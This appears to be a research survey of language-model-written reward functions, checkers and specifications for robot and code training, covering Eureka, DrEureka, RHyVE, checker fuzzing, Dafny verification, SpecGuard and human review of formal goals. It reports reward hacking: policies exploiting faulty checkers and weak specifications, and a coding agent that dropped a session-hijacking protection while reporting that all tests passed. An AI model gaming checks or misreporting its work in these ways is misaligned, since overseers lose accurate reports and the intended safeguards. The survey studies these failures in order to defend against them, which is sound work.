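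The learning algorithm could in principle maximise $F$ directly. For the cabinet, however, $F$ is 1 if the drawer is open by more than about 39 centimetres and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm moves almost at random, so it would score zero nearly every time and have nothing to learn from. A generated reward can also give the arm credit for moving towards the handle.

### From source code to a trained policy

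Eureka repeats the following steps:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that computes what the robot observes, such as joint positions and speeds. GPT-4 receives this code, the task description and some general advice on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of each other.
3. The learning algorithm trains one policy with each function that runs.
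4. The fitness function scores the policies, and the program keeps the reward function with the best one.
5. GPT-4 receives that function and a record of its training, and writes 16 revisions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, generating up to 400 reward functions. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors.

Writing 16 functions at once protects the search against faulty code. If each function fails to run with probability 0.7, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. In every environment, at least one of the first 16 functions ran.

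The training record in step 5 lists the fitness and the value of each part of the reward at regular intervals. In one search, GPT-4 wrote reward functions to make a humanoid robot run as fast as possible. The best function of the second round added $e^v$ to $e^h$, where $v$ is the forward speed and $h$ is the height of the torso.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed part, $e^v$ | 1.05 | 204.21 |
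| Height part, $e^h$ | 3.26 | 3.27 |
| Fitness | −0.05 | 3.67 |

GPT-4 concluded that the height part had little effect, since its value had barely changed. The fitness alone would not have shown GPT-4 that the speed part had grown to about 60 times the height part. GPT-4 replaced the two parts with $e^{v/5}$ and $e^{h/10}$, which brought them much closer in size, and subtracted a term for effort. The best fitness during training rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Some of the gain may be luck, because Eureka trains only one policy per reward function during the search.

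### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten simulated robots. Nine tasks came with the Isaac Gym simulator, including balancing a pole, hovering with a quadcopter and turning an object in one hand. The other 20, from a benchmark called Dexterity, require two robot hands to do things like catch an object or open a bottle.

The main baseline was the reward function that researchers had written for each task when they built the benchmarks. Five policies were trained with each final function, all using the same learning algorithm and settings that suit the human-written rewards.

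Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, for a total of 24 out of 29 (83%). According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, but this figure seems to include ties.

Since the Isaac tasks measure fitness in different units, Ma and colleagues converted the results to a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

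"Sparse" is the result of training on $F$ directly. A human reward that does better than Sparse scores 1. The average improvement over the human rewards was 52%, with each task's score limited to between 0 and 3. Without the limit, a few tasks would dominate the average; for example, one reward for the cabinet scored almost 12.

These results show that Eureka is good at maximising $F$. It chose among hundreds of reward functions by their $F$ scores, and the comparison with the human-written rewards used the same measure. The human designers may also have cared about things that $F$ leaves out, such as smooth movement. In a survey that the paper cites, 92% of practitioners reported tuning rewards by trial and error, but few designers would try 400 versions.

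The second baseline was Language to Rewards, an earlier system that gives the language model much less freedom. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had GPT-4 first describe the desired motion by filling in a template, then translate the description into settings for ready-made reward terms. The reward has the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

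Each $r_i$ measures how far a quantity, such as body height, is from a target $\psi_i$. The function $n_i$ turns that difference into a penalty, and $w_i$ is its weight. GPT-4 chooses only the terms, targets and weights. Yu and colleagues report that the system reliably handled 90% of their own 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for Code as Policies.

In the Eureka tests, Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on complicated ones. It did worse than even Eureka's first round, when both had tried 16 functions per search. Language to Rewards had one advantage, because its ready-made terms came partly from the human rewards. But Yu and colleagues had designed it to work with a planner that continuously recalculates the robot's movements and a person who corrects them. Ma and colleagues tested it without either.

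Ma and colleagues also changed parts of Eureka to see which ones mattered.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 sees the fitness but no values for the parts of the reward | Average normalised score on Isaac falls by 28.6% |
| 32 first drafts, no revision | Worse than two rounds of 16 on both benchmarks |
| GPT-3.5 replaces GPT-4 | Lower scores, but still at or above human level on most Isaac tasks |
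| The human reward serves as the first draft | Better than the human reward and standard Eureka on every task tried |

The GPT-3.5 result suggests that the search can make up for a weaker translator. LLM+P and Lang2LTL have no such search, so a weaker model makes more mistakes. The last row includes a task with a kettle and a bucket, where one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter for a task but are worse at combining them into a reward.

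### Two objectives, one inside the other

In Eureka, the learning algorithm optimizes a reward function written by GPT-4, while the search as a whole optimizes a fitness function written by people. The generated reward is therefore only a means to an end that people had already defined and could measure.

In the household robot example, a bedroom penalty of 0.05 per step was too small to keep the robot out, while 0.1 was enough. Suppose $F$ is 1 if the bottle and the can end up in the right places and the robot never enters the bedroom, and 0 otherwise. The reward with the smaller penalty then scores 0 and the other scores 1, so the search keeps the larger penalty without anyone having to calculate the threshold. But if $F$ checks only the bottle and the can, both rewards score 1, and the scores don't favor the longer route that avoids the bedroom.

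When the instruction and the fitness function conflict, the search can follow the fitness function. In the Dexterity task DoorOpenInward, the description given to GPT-4 is about closing an open door, but the fitness function appears to require an open one. The descriptions of two door-closing tasks seem to have the opposite mistake. A reward that matched such a description would score zero, and the search would favour one that encouraged the opposite behaviour.

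People can also leave out part of the task when they write $F$. The kettle task is to pour water into a bucket, but its fitness function checks only whether the spout is within about five centimetres of the bucket. A robot that holds the kettle there without tipping it would count as successful.

### Revising a reward without a score

Ma and colleagues describe a variant of Eureka for behaviour that is hard to measure, such as "running in a stable gait". GPT-4 writes one function per round instead of 16, and a person's comments replace both the fitness and the training record.

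Eureka also used a person's comments to revise its reward code while teaching a humanoid to run. The first reward produced a series of forward jumps from a squat, and the person asked for running. The second made the robot waddle like a duck with its torso close to the ground, and the third made it hop on one foot. In the fourth, GPT-4 dropped the penalty for a low torso that it had added in the third, and the person told it to put the penalty back. Twenty students then compared videos of the final robot and the best robot from the standard search. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, although it ran a little more slowly. The fitness function measured only forward progress, so the standard search did not favor a natural gait.

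The person in this experiment noticed the missing torso penalty, but another fault stayed in the code until the end. The part of the reward commented "Penalize for jumping (both feet off the ground)" reads positions 54 and 55 of the robot's observations. According to the simulator code printed in the paper, those positions hold the forces on two joints, and the foot sensors come later in the list. The code also sums the result over all the simulated robots and subtracts the same total from each robot's reward, so it cannot penalize only the robots that jump. The behaviour improved anyway, and watching the video would not have revealed the fault.

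Language to Rewards normally works without a score. The user watches the simulated robot and corrects it in ordinary language. Yu and colleagues taught a four-legged robot to moonwalk on its hind legs with four such instructions, and they measured success rates only in their evaluation. In one of these tests, GPT-4 wrote the reward without first describing the motion. It often rewarded an open drawer but omitted a reward for moving the hand to the handle. A user would have to notice this kind of mistake, which is easy when the hand stays where it is. A policy that does the task in an unwanted way can be harder to recognise, especially if the problem occurs only in situations the user never watches.

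### Successful rewards that look different from human ones

Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka's rewards with the human rewards on the Isaac tasks. They calculated both rewards at every step of a training run and measured the correlation between them. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human rewards but led to better results. Correlations were lower on harder tasks, and a few successful rewards correlated negatively with the human ones.

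The Eureka paper concludes that the method can discover new principles of reward design that may run counter to human intuition. Its rewards correlate less with human rewards on hard tasks, which fits this view because human rewards are probably further from optimal on those tasks. But hard tasks also involve more variables and so allow more ways to write a reward, which means the correlation might fall even if the human rewards were excellent.

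Two rewards can be negatively correlated and still favour the same behaviour. Suppose a robot has to walk eight metres and covers 4, 2, 1 and 1 metres in four steps. One reward is minus the distance remaining after each step, and the other is the distance covered in that step.

| Step | Minus the remaining distance | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

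The correlation is about −0.97 because the robot makes most of its progress while it is still far away. Both rewards still favour reaching the end quickly, as long as later rewards count for less.

The paper prints two of the negatively correlated rewards. The cabinet reward, with a correlation of −0.30, is unusual but makes sense. It contains the term $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open in metres. At 39 centimetres this term is about 2,440, while the two terms for reaching and grasping the handle are at most 1 each. A human designer might have thought that scale excessive, so this example somewhat supports the idea of a new design principle.

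The reward for turning an object in one hand, with a correlation of −0.26, looks more like a mistake. The simulator stores each orientation as four numbers, called a quaternion. Multiplying the matching numbers of two quaternions and adding the results gives $q$, which is 1 if the orientations are the same and 0 if they are half a turn apart. GPT-4's code takes the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$ as the distance to the target, so the distance is 0 both when the object matches the target and when it is half a turn away. Each orientation has a second valid quaternion with all the signs reversed, and the code happens to work for that version.

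| Turn still needed | Rotation reward | Rotation reward with signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 60° | 0.94 | 1.54 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.65 |

In the middle column, an object that is half a turn off earns the same reward as one in the right position. The code comment also wrongly gives the distance as between 0 and 1. Still, the hand trained with this reward outperformed the one trained with the human-written reward, with a normalised score of 1.45. Perhaps it learned mainly from the cases in the right-hand column, or the rest of the reward was enough. Correcting the formula and retraining would show whether the error helped, hurt or made no difference.

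Another generated reward for the same task includes `angular_velocity_penalty`, which GPT-4 introduced to penalize large angular velocities. For a speed $\omega$ above 5, the penalty is $e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$. It falls from 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 to 0.007 at 5.5, so faster spinning is penalized less. The best fitness still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after GPT-4 added this penalty.

Such cases suggest a less favorable interpretation of the correlation finding. Eureka's code is readable, as Ma and colleagues point out, but names and comments that match the task description are poor evidence of what a function rewards. Even someone who understands the function correctly can't be sure how the trained robot will behave. Eureka can tolerate such faults because it measures the result of training with a fitness score. In a pipeline without one, someone would have to find the faults in the code or notice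 their effects.

### Safety instructions on real robots

*Text2Reward* (2023) also uses free-form code instead of templates. A language model writes complete reward programs from a compact description of the environment, and people can then refine them by giving feedback. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained with the generated code did about as well as or better than those trained with expert-written code, in both success rate and learning speed.

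A high score in simulation does not guarantee that a policy works on a real robot. A simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, so Eureka's search tends to favour rewards without safety terms. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) therefore added safety instructions to the task description. For a four-legged robot that should run at two metres per second, the prompt also included instructions to hold the torso steady at a height of 0.34 metres, move the legs smoothly and keep the joints within their limits.

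GPT-4 responded with a reward that multiplies five parts, for speed, torso height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. The joint-limit part is 0 if any joint exceeds its range, so a robot earns nothing for running at the right speed with an overextended leg. DrEureka also uses domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties during training to prepare the policy for the real world. GPT-4 chose the ranges for these properties. The team then measured the robot's speed on a five-metre track.

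| Reward and training | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Human reward and human randomisation | 1.32 |
| Eureka's reward, no randomisation | 0.00 |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomisation | 1.21 |
| DrEureka's reward, GPT-4's randomisation (average of 16 versions) | 1.66 |

The second and third rows differ in the safety instructions, which apparently made the difference between a robot that could not walk and one that nearly matched the human design. The comparison covers one task and one final reward from each method, so it does not show how reliably such instructions work.

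The fitness function for this task measures only how close the robot's speed is to the target. The search doesn't check whether GPT-4 followed the safety instructions, so a reward function with weak safety terms could be selected if its policy ran at the right speed in simulation. Until somebody tries the policy on the robot, DrEureka depends on GPT-4's translation of the safety requirements, much as LLM+P depends on its language model's translation.

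People also put some of their expertise into the prompts. For a task where the robot balances on a yoga ball, they told GPT-4 to scale any torque term by about 0.00001. The real robot stayed on the ball for 15 seconds on average, with a person holding a loose strap in case it fell.

### Later searches and their scores

Newer systems organise the search differently. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, starts from a simplified version of an existing human-designed reward and has the model modify and combine candidates in three stages. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives language models three roles. An Explorer proposes unusual rewards, a Guardian makes cautious changes to keep training stable, and an Evolver combines successful rewards. The system shifts from exploring to refining as the search goes on. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward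 Design* (2025) trains the model that writes the reward programs. Each program is used to train a policy, and the policy's performance on validation tasks serves as the model's reward. Because these systems change the search, their results are weak evidence of how much a newer model's first draft would improve on GPT-4's.

In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) question whether a single ranking of candidates is enough. They copy a partly trained policy, briefly continue training each copy with a different reward, and compare the results. Early in training the rankings were unreliable, because a weak policy rarely reaches the states where the rewards differ. On the cabinet task, a short warm-up with one reward before switching to another raised the average peak success from 0.21 to 0.64 with one set of model-written rewards, but only from 0.15 to 0.21 with another. Each average covers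 eight training runs, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that one schedule suits every set.

They also found that policies can lose what they have learned. With a set of hand-structured rewards, training without a warm-up reached an average peak of 0.215 but finished at 0.022. Eureka's published results use the best of ten checkpoints from each training run, for both the human rewards and its own, so they may overstate how well the policies performed at the end of training.

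Wu and colleagues still use a measure of task success to compare the rewards. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that automated reward design in general still needs some human-engineered metrics, and argues for creating them automatically. That would save work, but a language model would then write both the reward and the metric used to judge it. If its metric for the household robot left out the bedroom, the search could select a reward that sends the robot through the bedroom, with a perfect score.

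## How model-written reward code fails

A small mistake in reward code can have a disproportionately large effect, because the learning algorithm compares a huge number of behaviours and moves towards whichever scores highest. A behaviour that exploits the mistake may be rare at first, but if it scores higher than doing the task, training makes it common. Eureka can use its fitness score to reject such a reward, but only after a training run.

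### Paid to walk back and forth

Suppose a robot stands four steps from a goal, and a language model has written this reward:

```python
def reward(before, after):
    r = 0.0
    if after.distance < before.distance:
        r += 0.5        # one step closer
    if after.distance == 0:
        r += 10.0       # goal reached, the run ends here
    return r
```

The code charges nothing for a step back. With γ = 0.99, walking straight to the goal earns

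$$0.5\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3) + 10 \cdot 0.99^3 \approx 11.7$$

A robot that steps forward, back, forward and so on forever earns 0.5 at every other step:

$$0.5\,(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 25.1$$

The best policy under this code earns slightly more, about 25.6, by taking three steps towards the goal and then going back and forth right beside it.

Raising the goal reward above about 24.4 would make the robot finish, but this threshold depends on γ. With γ = 0.999, the threshold rises to about 249, so a routine change to the training settings could bring the fault back.

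A more general repair is to charge for lost progress as well as paying for gains. Potential-based shaping does this with a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the robot, let Φ be −0.5 times the distance to the goal. A step from distance 4 to distance 3 then pays 0.99 · (−1.5) + 2 = 0.515, and the step back costs 0.48. Over a whole run almost everything cancels. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, which leaves

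$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term on the right is zero if the run ends at the goal, where Φ = 0, and approaches zero if the run never ends. Every behaviour that starts four steps from the goal therefore gets the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀) = 2.

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With 0.5 per step closer | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
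| Walk to the goal | 9.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Go back and forth forever | 0 | 25.1 | 2.0 |

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general result in 1999. Adding a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is any function of the state, does not change which policies are optimal. This holds even if Φ is a poor guess about progress, although a poor guess may slow learning.

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, whether or not that reward matches the instruction. If the penalty for entering the owner's bedroom is too small, the best policy still goes through the bedroom after shaping. The guarantee also requires the bonus to have exactly this form, and a language model may not write it that way. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make this point about the rewards in their own experiments in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*,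 and add that even a one-time bonus, which a robot can't collect repeatedly, may change which route scores best.

### Common mistakes in grid worlds

Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for 13 environments and trained an agent with each function. Nine of the environments come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Without extra rewards, it earns nothing until it reaches the goal. The other four environments simulate robots, two that reach for a target and two that run.

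The researchers read the generated code and found two recurring mistakes:

- Reward flooding means that small payments at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function for DoorKey paid 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.
- Misreading the interface means, for instance, that the code mixes up the numbers that stand for the agent's actions, or reads a data field that doesn't exist.

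They also saw a few bonuses that were too small to guide the agent. The flooding case works like that of the back-and-forth robot. With the team's γ of 0.99, an endless series of forward steps has a discounted return of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, while MiniGrid's reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

To repair such rewards, the team used a short diagnostic loop:

1. The agent trains for 500 episodes with the current reward.
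2. If it succeeds in at least 95% of them, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise a program applies simple rules. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses without doing the task. If both numbers are below 0.1, the bonuses may be too weak.
4. Haiku receives its code, the numbers, any warnings and a list of common mistakes, and writes a new version.

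After at most three rounds, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes with the final reward. Like Eureka, this loop needs a human-defined measure of success.

The table shows the average success rate over ten runs for six of the grid tasks. Each run had its own generated reward.

| Task | No extra reward | First draft | After the loop | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, small | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
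| DoorKey, large | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the small DoorKey, LavaGap and FourRooms, Haiku's first drafts did worse than no extra reward. In FourRooms the human-written reward did worst, so the task itself may be a bad fit for this kind of bonus. On the remaining three grid tasks, no method exceeded 8%.

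The 58.3% success rate for the large DoorKey is an average over reward functions with very different results. When the team trained ten agents with the same function, the standard deviation of the success rate was only 0.3 percentage points. With ten different functions it was 47.5 points, which is possible only if many functions worked almost always and many others almost never. A user who asks for one reward function could get either kind.

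### How much the diagnosis helped

A good part of the large gains after the loop came from the list of common mistakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with less feedback. When Haiku got only the numbers and a request for a better version, its rewards reached 68.6% on the large DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When it also got the list, but no warnings about its own code, they reached 87.6% and 70.7%.

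Haiku could have been given that list from the start. A stricter test therefore provided the list and a complete description of the interface before the first draft, and included two stronger models.

| Model | DoorKey, first draft | DoorKey, after the loop | KeyCorridor, first draft | KeyCorridor, after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
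| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences between first draft and final version is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Picking the best of several versions also did about as well as diagnosis. Without warnings, Haiku wrote two candidates and then two revisions of the better one, and the best of the four reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor.

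The better prompt eliminated nonexistent fields and invalid actions from all the functions the team evaluated. Other faults remained, even with Opus 5. Its average and spread on DoorKey are consistent with nine drafts that worked almost perfectly and one that reached about 11%. MiniGrid is also a popular set of environments, so the models may have seen its code or descriptions in training, and writing reward code for an unfamiliar robot could be harder.

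The diagnostic rules can be wrong too. The tasks for the two running robots have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero in every episode, even though average rewards were around 2,000. The rule meant to detect agents collecting bonuses without doing the task fired in every round, and Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward. One of the robots finished with a score of 525, compared with 882 when the agent trained for as many episodes with the simulator's own reward. Even on KeyCorridor, where success is defined, three runs with this rule averaged 71% success, compared with 100% for three runs without it.

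### The best reward can change during training

Selecting one of several drafts of reward code assumes that the same draft is best throughout training. In RHyVE, Wu and colleagues treat each generated reward as a hypothesis and retest it as the policy improves.

The cabinet task shows why the ranking of rewards may change as the arm learns. An untrained arm learns more from a reward for moving towards the handle than from one given only when the drawer is open. Once the arm can grasp the handle, the reward for approaching it may keep the arm hovering there, and the reward for an open drawer works better.

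RHyVE compares the rewards by briefly training copies of the current policy. Let $J_t(h_k)$ be the success of the copy that starts from checkpoint $t$ and trains for some more steps with reward $h_k$. The margin is the lead of the best reward $\hat h_t$ over the runner-up:

$$m_t = J_t(\hat h_t) - \max_{h_j \neq \hat h_t} J_t(h_j)$$

A comparison counts as reliable if the same reward wins at least three quarters of the repeated tests and the lower end of the confidence interval for the margin is above 0.01. If one reward wins every reliable comparison, RHyVE uses it throughout. If another reward overtakes it and stays ahead, RHyVE switches to that one. RHyVE does not switch if the results are unclear.

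For the cabinet task, Wu and colleagues ran this test with three rewards they had structured by hand, called A, B and C here. The table shows which reward won most often, with reliable comparisons in bold.

| Checkpoint | 50 more steps | 100 more steps | 200 more steps | 400 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A | A | A | A |
| 1,000 | B | C | **C** | **C** |
| 1,500 | **B** | **B** | C | **C** |
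| 2,000 | B | B | C | C |

The winner changes as the policy improves, but it also depends on the length of the test. At checkpoint 1,500, short tests reliably favour B and the longest reliably favours C. The first two rows fit the finding that early rankings are unreliable, but no comparison at the last checkpoint was reliable either.

With these hand-structured rewards, a short warm-up before the switch raised average peak success from 0.215 to 0.389 and success at the end of training from 0.022 to 0.163. The eight runs varied so much that a difference in peaks at least this large would appear about 30% of the time even if the warm-up had no effect. A warm-up twice as long reached a peak of only 0.233. Training without a warm-up reached a peak of 0.339 when given the extra computation that the tests use, but fell to 0.019 by the end.

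Wu and colleagues also tried to smooth the switch with potential-based shaping, using the partly trained policy's estimates of future reward as Φ. Peak success was 0.314 and final success was 0.036, both lower than with an abrupt switch. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the best possible policy, not the one a limited training run finds.

The evidence for model-written rewards is more limited. The best reward appears to have changed during training in seven of eight runs with one set of rewards and four of eight with another. Wu and colleagues chose a schedule for each set using some runs and tested it on five others. For the second set, they chose a warm-up, which reached an average peak of 0.80. For the first set, they chose to train without a warm-up, and the paper gives two different averages for the result, 0.125 and 0.298.

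### Feeding wrong answers to a checker

Some faults in reward code can be found before any training. When a language model learns mathematics or programming by reinforcement learning, a program often checks each answer, and the result is the reward. A checker that accepts wrong answers rewards the model for producing them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests such checkers by fuzzing, which means running a program on many deliberately awkward inputs.

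Ray built faulty checkers for three kinds of output and counted how many wrong answers they accepted.

| Output to check | Example of a planted fault | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to arithmetic problems | Takes the first number in the text as the answer | 83.2% |
| Structured commands to other software | Checks that the required fields exist, but not their values | 86.9% |
| Short programs | Accepts a program that only prints the expected text | 55.7% |

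Stricter versions of the checkers accepted none of the same wrong answers. For structured commands, checking the values was the most useful single repair, reducing the number of wrong answers accepted from 374 to 187 of 500. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search over a fixed set of answer templates needed at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that the faulty arithmetic checker accepted. After longer optimisation against that checker, the average reward was 0.97, but only 15% of the answers were correct.

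Ray planted these faults, so the rates measure how well fuzzing exposes a fault and how quickly a search exploits it, not how often checkers written by people or models are faulty. Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the right number but didn't present it in the required form of a final answer, so this is more a difference in standards than a bug. Jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong commands, but only because it couldn't read any of them, so the result is no evidence that it would reject a wrong command it could read.

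The same method would work for a robot's reward code. Before training, a program could score a few prepared sequences of moves. For the robot four steps from its goal, walking to the goal would score 11.7, standing still 0, and stepping back and forth 25.1, which exposes the fault in a fraction of a second. However, the test finds only tricks that somebody has thought of, and a learning algorithm can come across others.

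### Specifications that are too weak

A checker can also work correctly and still reward the wrong thing. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write Dafny programs. A program earned the full reward if Dafny's verifier proved that it met its specification, and a tenth of that if it only compiled. On tasks outside the training set, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

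Some of this gain came from weak specifications. The specification for a task about packing cowbells into boxes required only that the result not be negative, so the verifier correctly accepted a program that always returned zero. In another task, the specification contained a function that computes the answer, and the model's program just called it. Tan looked closely at only five tasks, so the share of the gain that came from such shortcuts is unknown.

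Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 tasks for how faithful their specifications were, how much of the answer they gave away and how difficult they were. About half, 1,149, passed the filter. The filter also removed tasks that were merely too easy, so the share removed doesn't measure how many specifications were defective. Training on the remaining tasks was harder, and the best average reward was 0.247. The specifications came from an existing benchmark, and it is unclear whether people or models wrote them, so they are only indirect evidence about model-written objectives.

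### Proving that a task contradicts itself

Tests for a program can also contradict the task description. A coding agent then has to choose between them, and it may drop an important requirement to pass the tests. In one case, the task description required keeping a protection against hijacked login sessions, but the agent removed it and reported that all tests passed.

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for such contradictions before the agent starts. Their system uses Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every proof. A run has four steps:

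1. A language model reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification.
2. In a separate step, the model translates the tests into Lean.
3. It then writes a connector, which feeds the inputs from the tests to the specification and compares the results.
4. If the specification fails a test, Lean checks a proof that no program $f$ can satisfy both sides:

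$$\neg\,\exists f\; \big(\text{Spec}(f) \wedge \text{Test}(f)\big)$$

One task requires years to have four digits, so that year 1 becomes "0001". The altered test requires "001" instead, so no program can both follow the instructions and pass the test.

Biyani and Dvijotham took 349 programming tasks from real software projects and altered each task's tests to contradict its description. For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol also judged each task directly, with the majority of five votes deciding.

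| Method | Contradiction found | Declared sound | Inconclusive | False alarms on unaltered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| SpecGuard with Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

With the same model, SpecGuard wrongly cleared about a fifth as many tasks as the judge did, but it found slightly fewer contradictions. Its advantage comes from reporting many of the remaining tasks as inconclusive. A user who held back the inconclusive tasks as well as those flagged as contradictory would stop about 92% of the contradictory tasks and about 24% of the sound ones. SpecGuard produced formal proofs for about half the altered tasks with either model. On 22 genuine contradictions from public software projects, it found nine, cleared one and couldn't decide on twelve.

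These rates measure how well SpecGuard finds contradictions that researchers created or had already confirmed. They don't measure how common contradictions are, and they don't concern model-written tests. But language models did write the specifications, so the quality of those specifications is direct evidence. On 187 small programming problems that also had human-written specifications, Lean proved that 180 of the model-written ones (96.3%) were equivalent to the human-written ones. Some of the other seven may also be correct but harder to prove equivalent.

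The formalisations for the larger tasks were less reliable. An expert checked 60 of them, all from cases where SpecGuard had correctly proved a contradiction, and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. All 30 from Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 were faithful, and the six spurious ones came from Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the sample contains only correct verdicts, faulty formalisations could be more common among the rest. The researchers also examined 99 wrong verdicts and found the connector at fault in 69%, the specification in 20% and Lean's proof checking in none.

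One of the correct verdicts involved a task to make a plotting program save a figure, where the altered test required an error instead. The generated specification could not represent an error, so the connector reported a failed test without checking what the test required. Lean would have accepted the same proof for a sound test.

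## Whether people can check a formal goal that a model wrote

A formal goal is a piece of text, so a person can read it, unlike a goal that exists only inside a neural network. It is often short, it exists before the robot moves, and it stays the same while the solver works. A program can also test it on example behaviours, and a second person or model can review it. These checks are the best argument for relying on an objective that a language model wrote, and they don't require anyone to trust the model itself.

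The goal for the mustard bottle and the soup can fits on one line, and a program can confirm that the planner received exactly the text that the owner approved. Larger objectives, such as a domain file with 22 actions, are harder to read. Fixing the text of reward code in advance doesn't determine the behaviour, since even Eureka's successful rewards often correlated only weakly with human ones. The rest of the case depends on whether readers, tests and second opinions detect wrong goals.

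### Judging specifications in a game

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) had 62 people judge whether a specification guaranteed a win in a game of capture the flag on a grid. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL but adds numbers and time limits. For example, `G[0,20] (d > 1)` means that the distance d stays above 1 from step 0 to step 20.

Let $L(\varphi)$ be the set of runs that satisfy a specification φ, and $W$ the set of runs that win. The specification is valid if at least one run satisfies it and every run that satisfies it wins:

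$$\varnothing \neq L(\varphi) \subseteq W$$

Suppose a robot wins if it reaches the goal within 30 steps and never comes within one space of a red player, and the specification is

```
F[0,30] at_goal ∧ G[0,20] (d > 1)
```

A direct route of 12 steps satisfies the specification and wins. A robot that waits until step 21, brushes past the red player and arrives at step 30 also satisfies it but loses. The specification is therefore invalid, however many winning routes it allows.

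Each participant received 30 of 60 such cases and chose one of three answers for each: valid, invalid because no plan exists, or invalid because the blue team could lose. They earned money for every correct answer. The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

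Participants erred towards approval. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. For somebody checking a model's goal, wrongly approving it is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting it, because a silent mistranslation usually allows some behaviour that the user would like.

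Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, and its correlation with the score was 0.28. The 13 people who counted as familiar were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The English version replaced every symbol, so unfamiliar notation cannot fully explain their errors. Length and nesting had no significant effect either, although no specification had more than 49 symbols.

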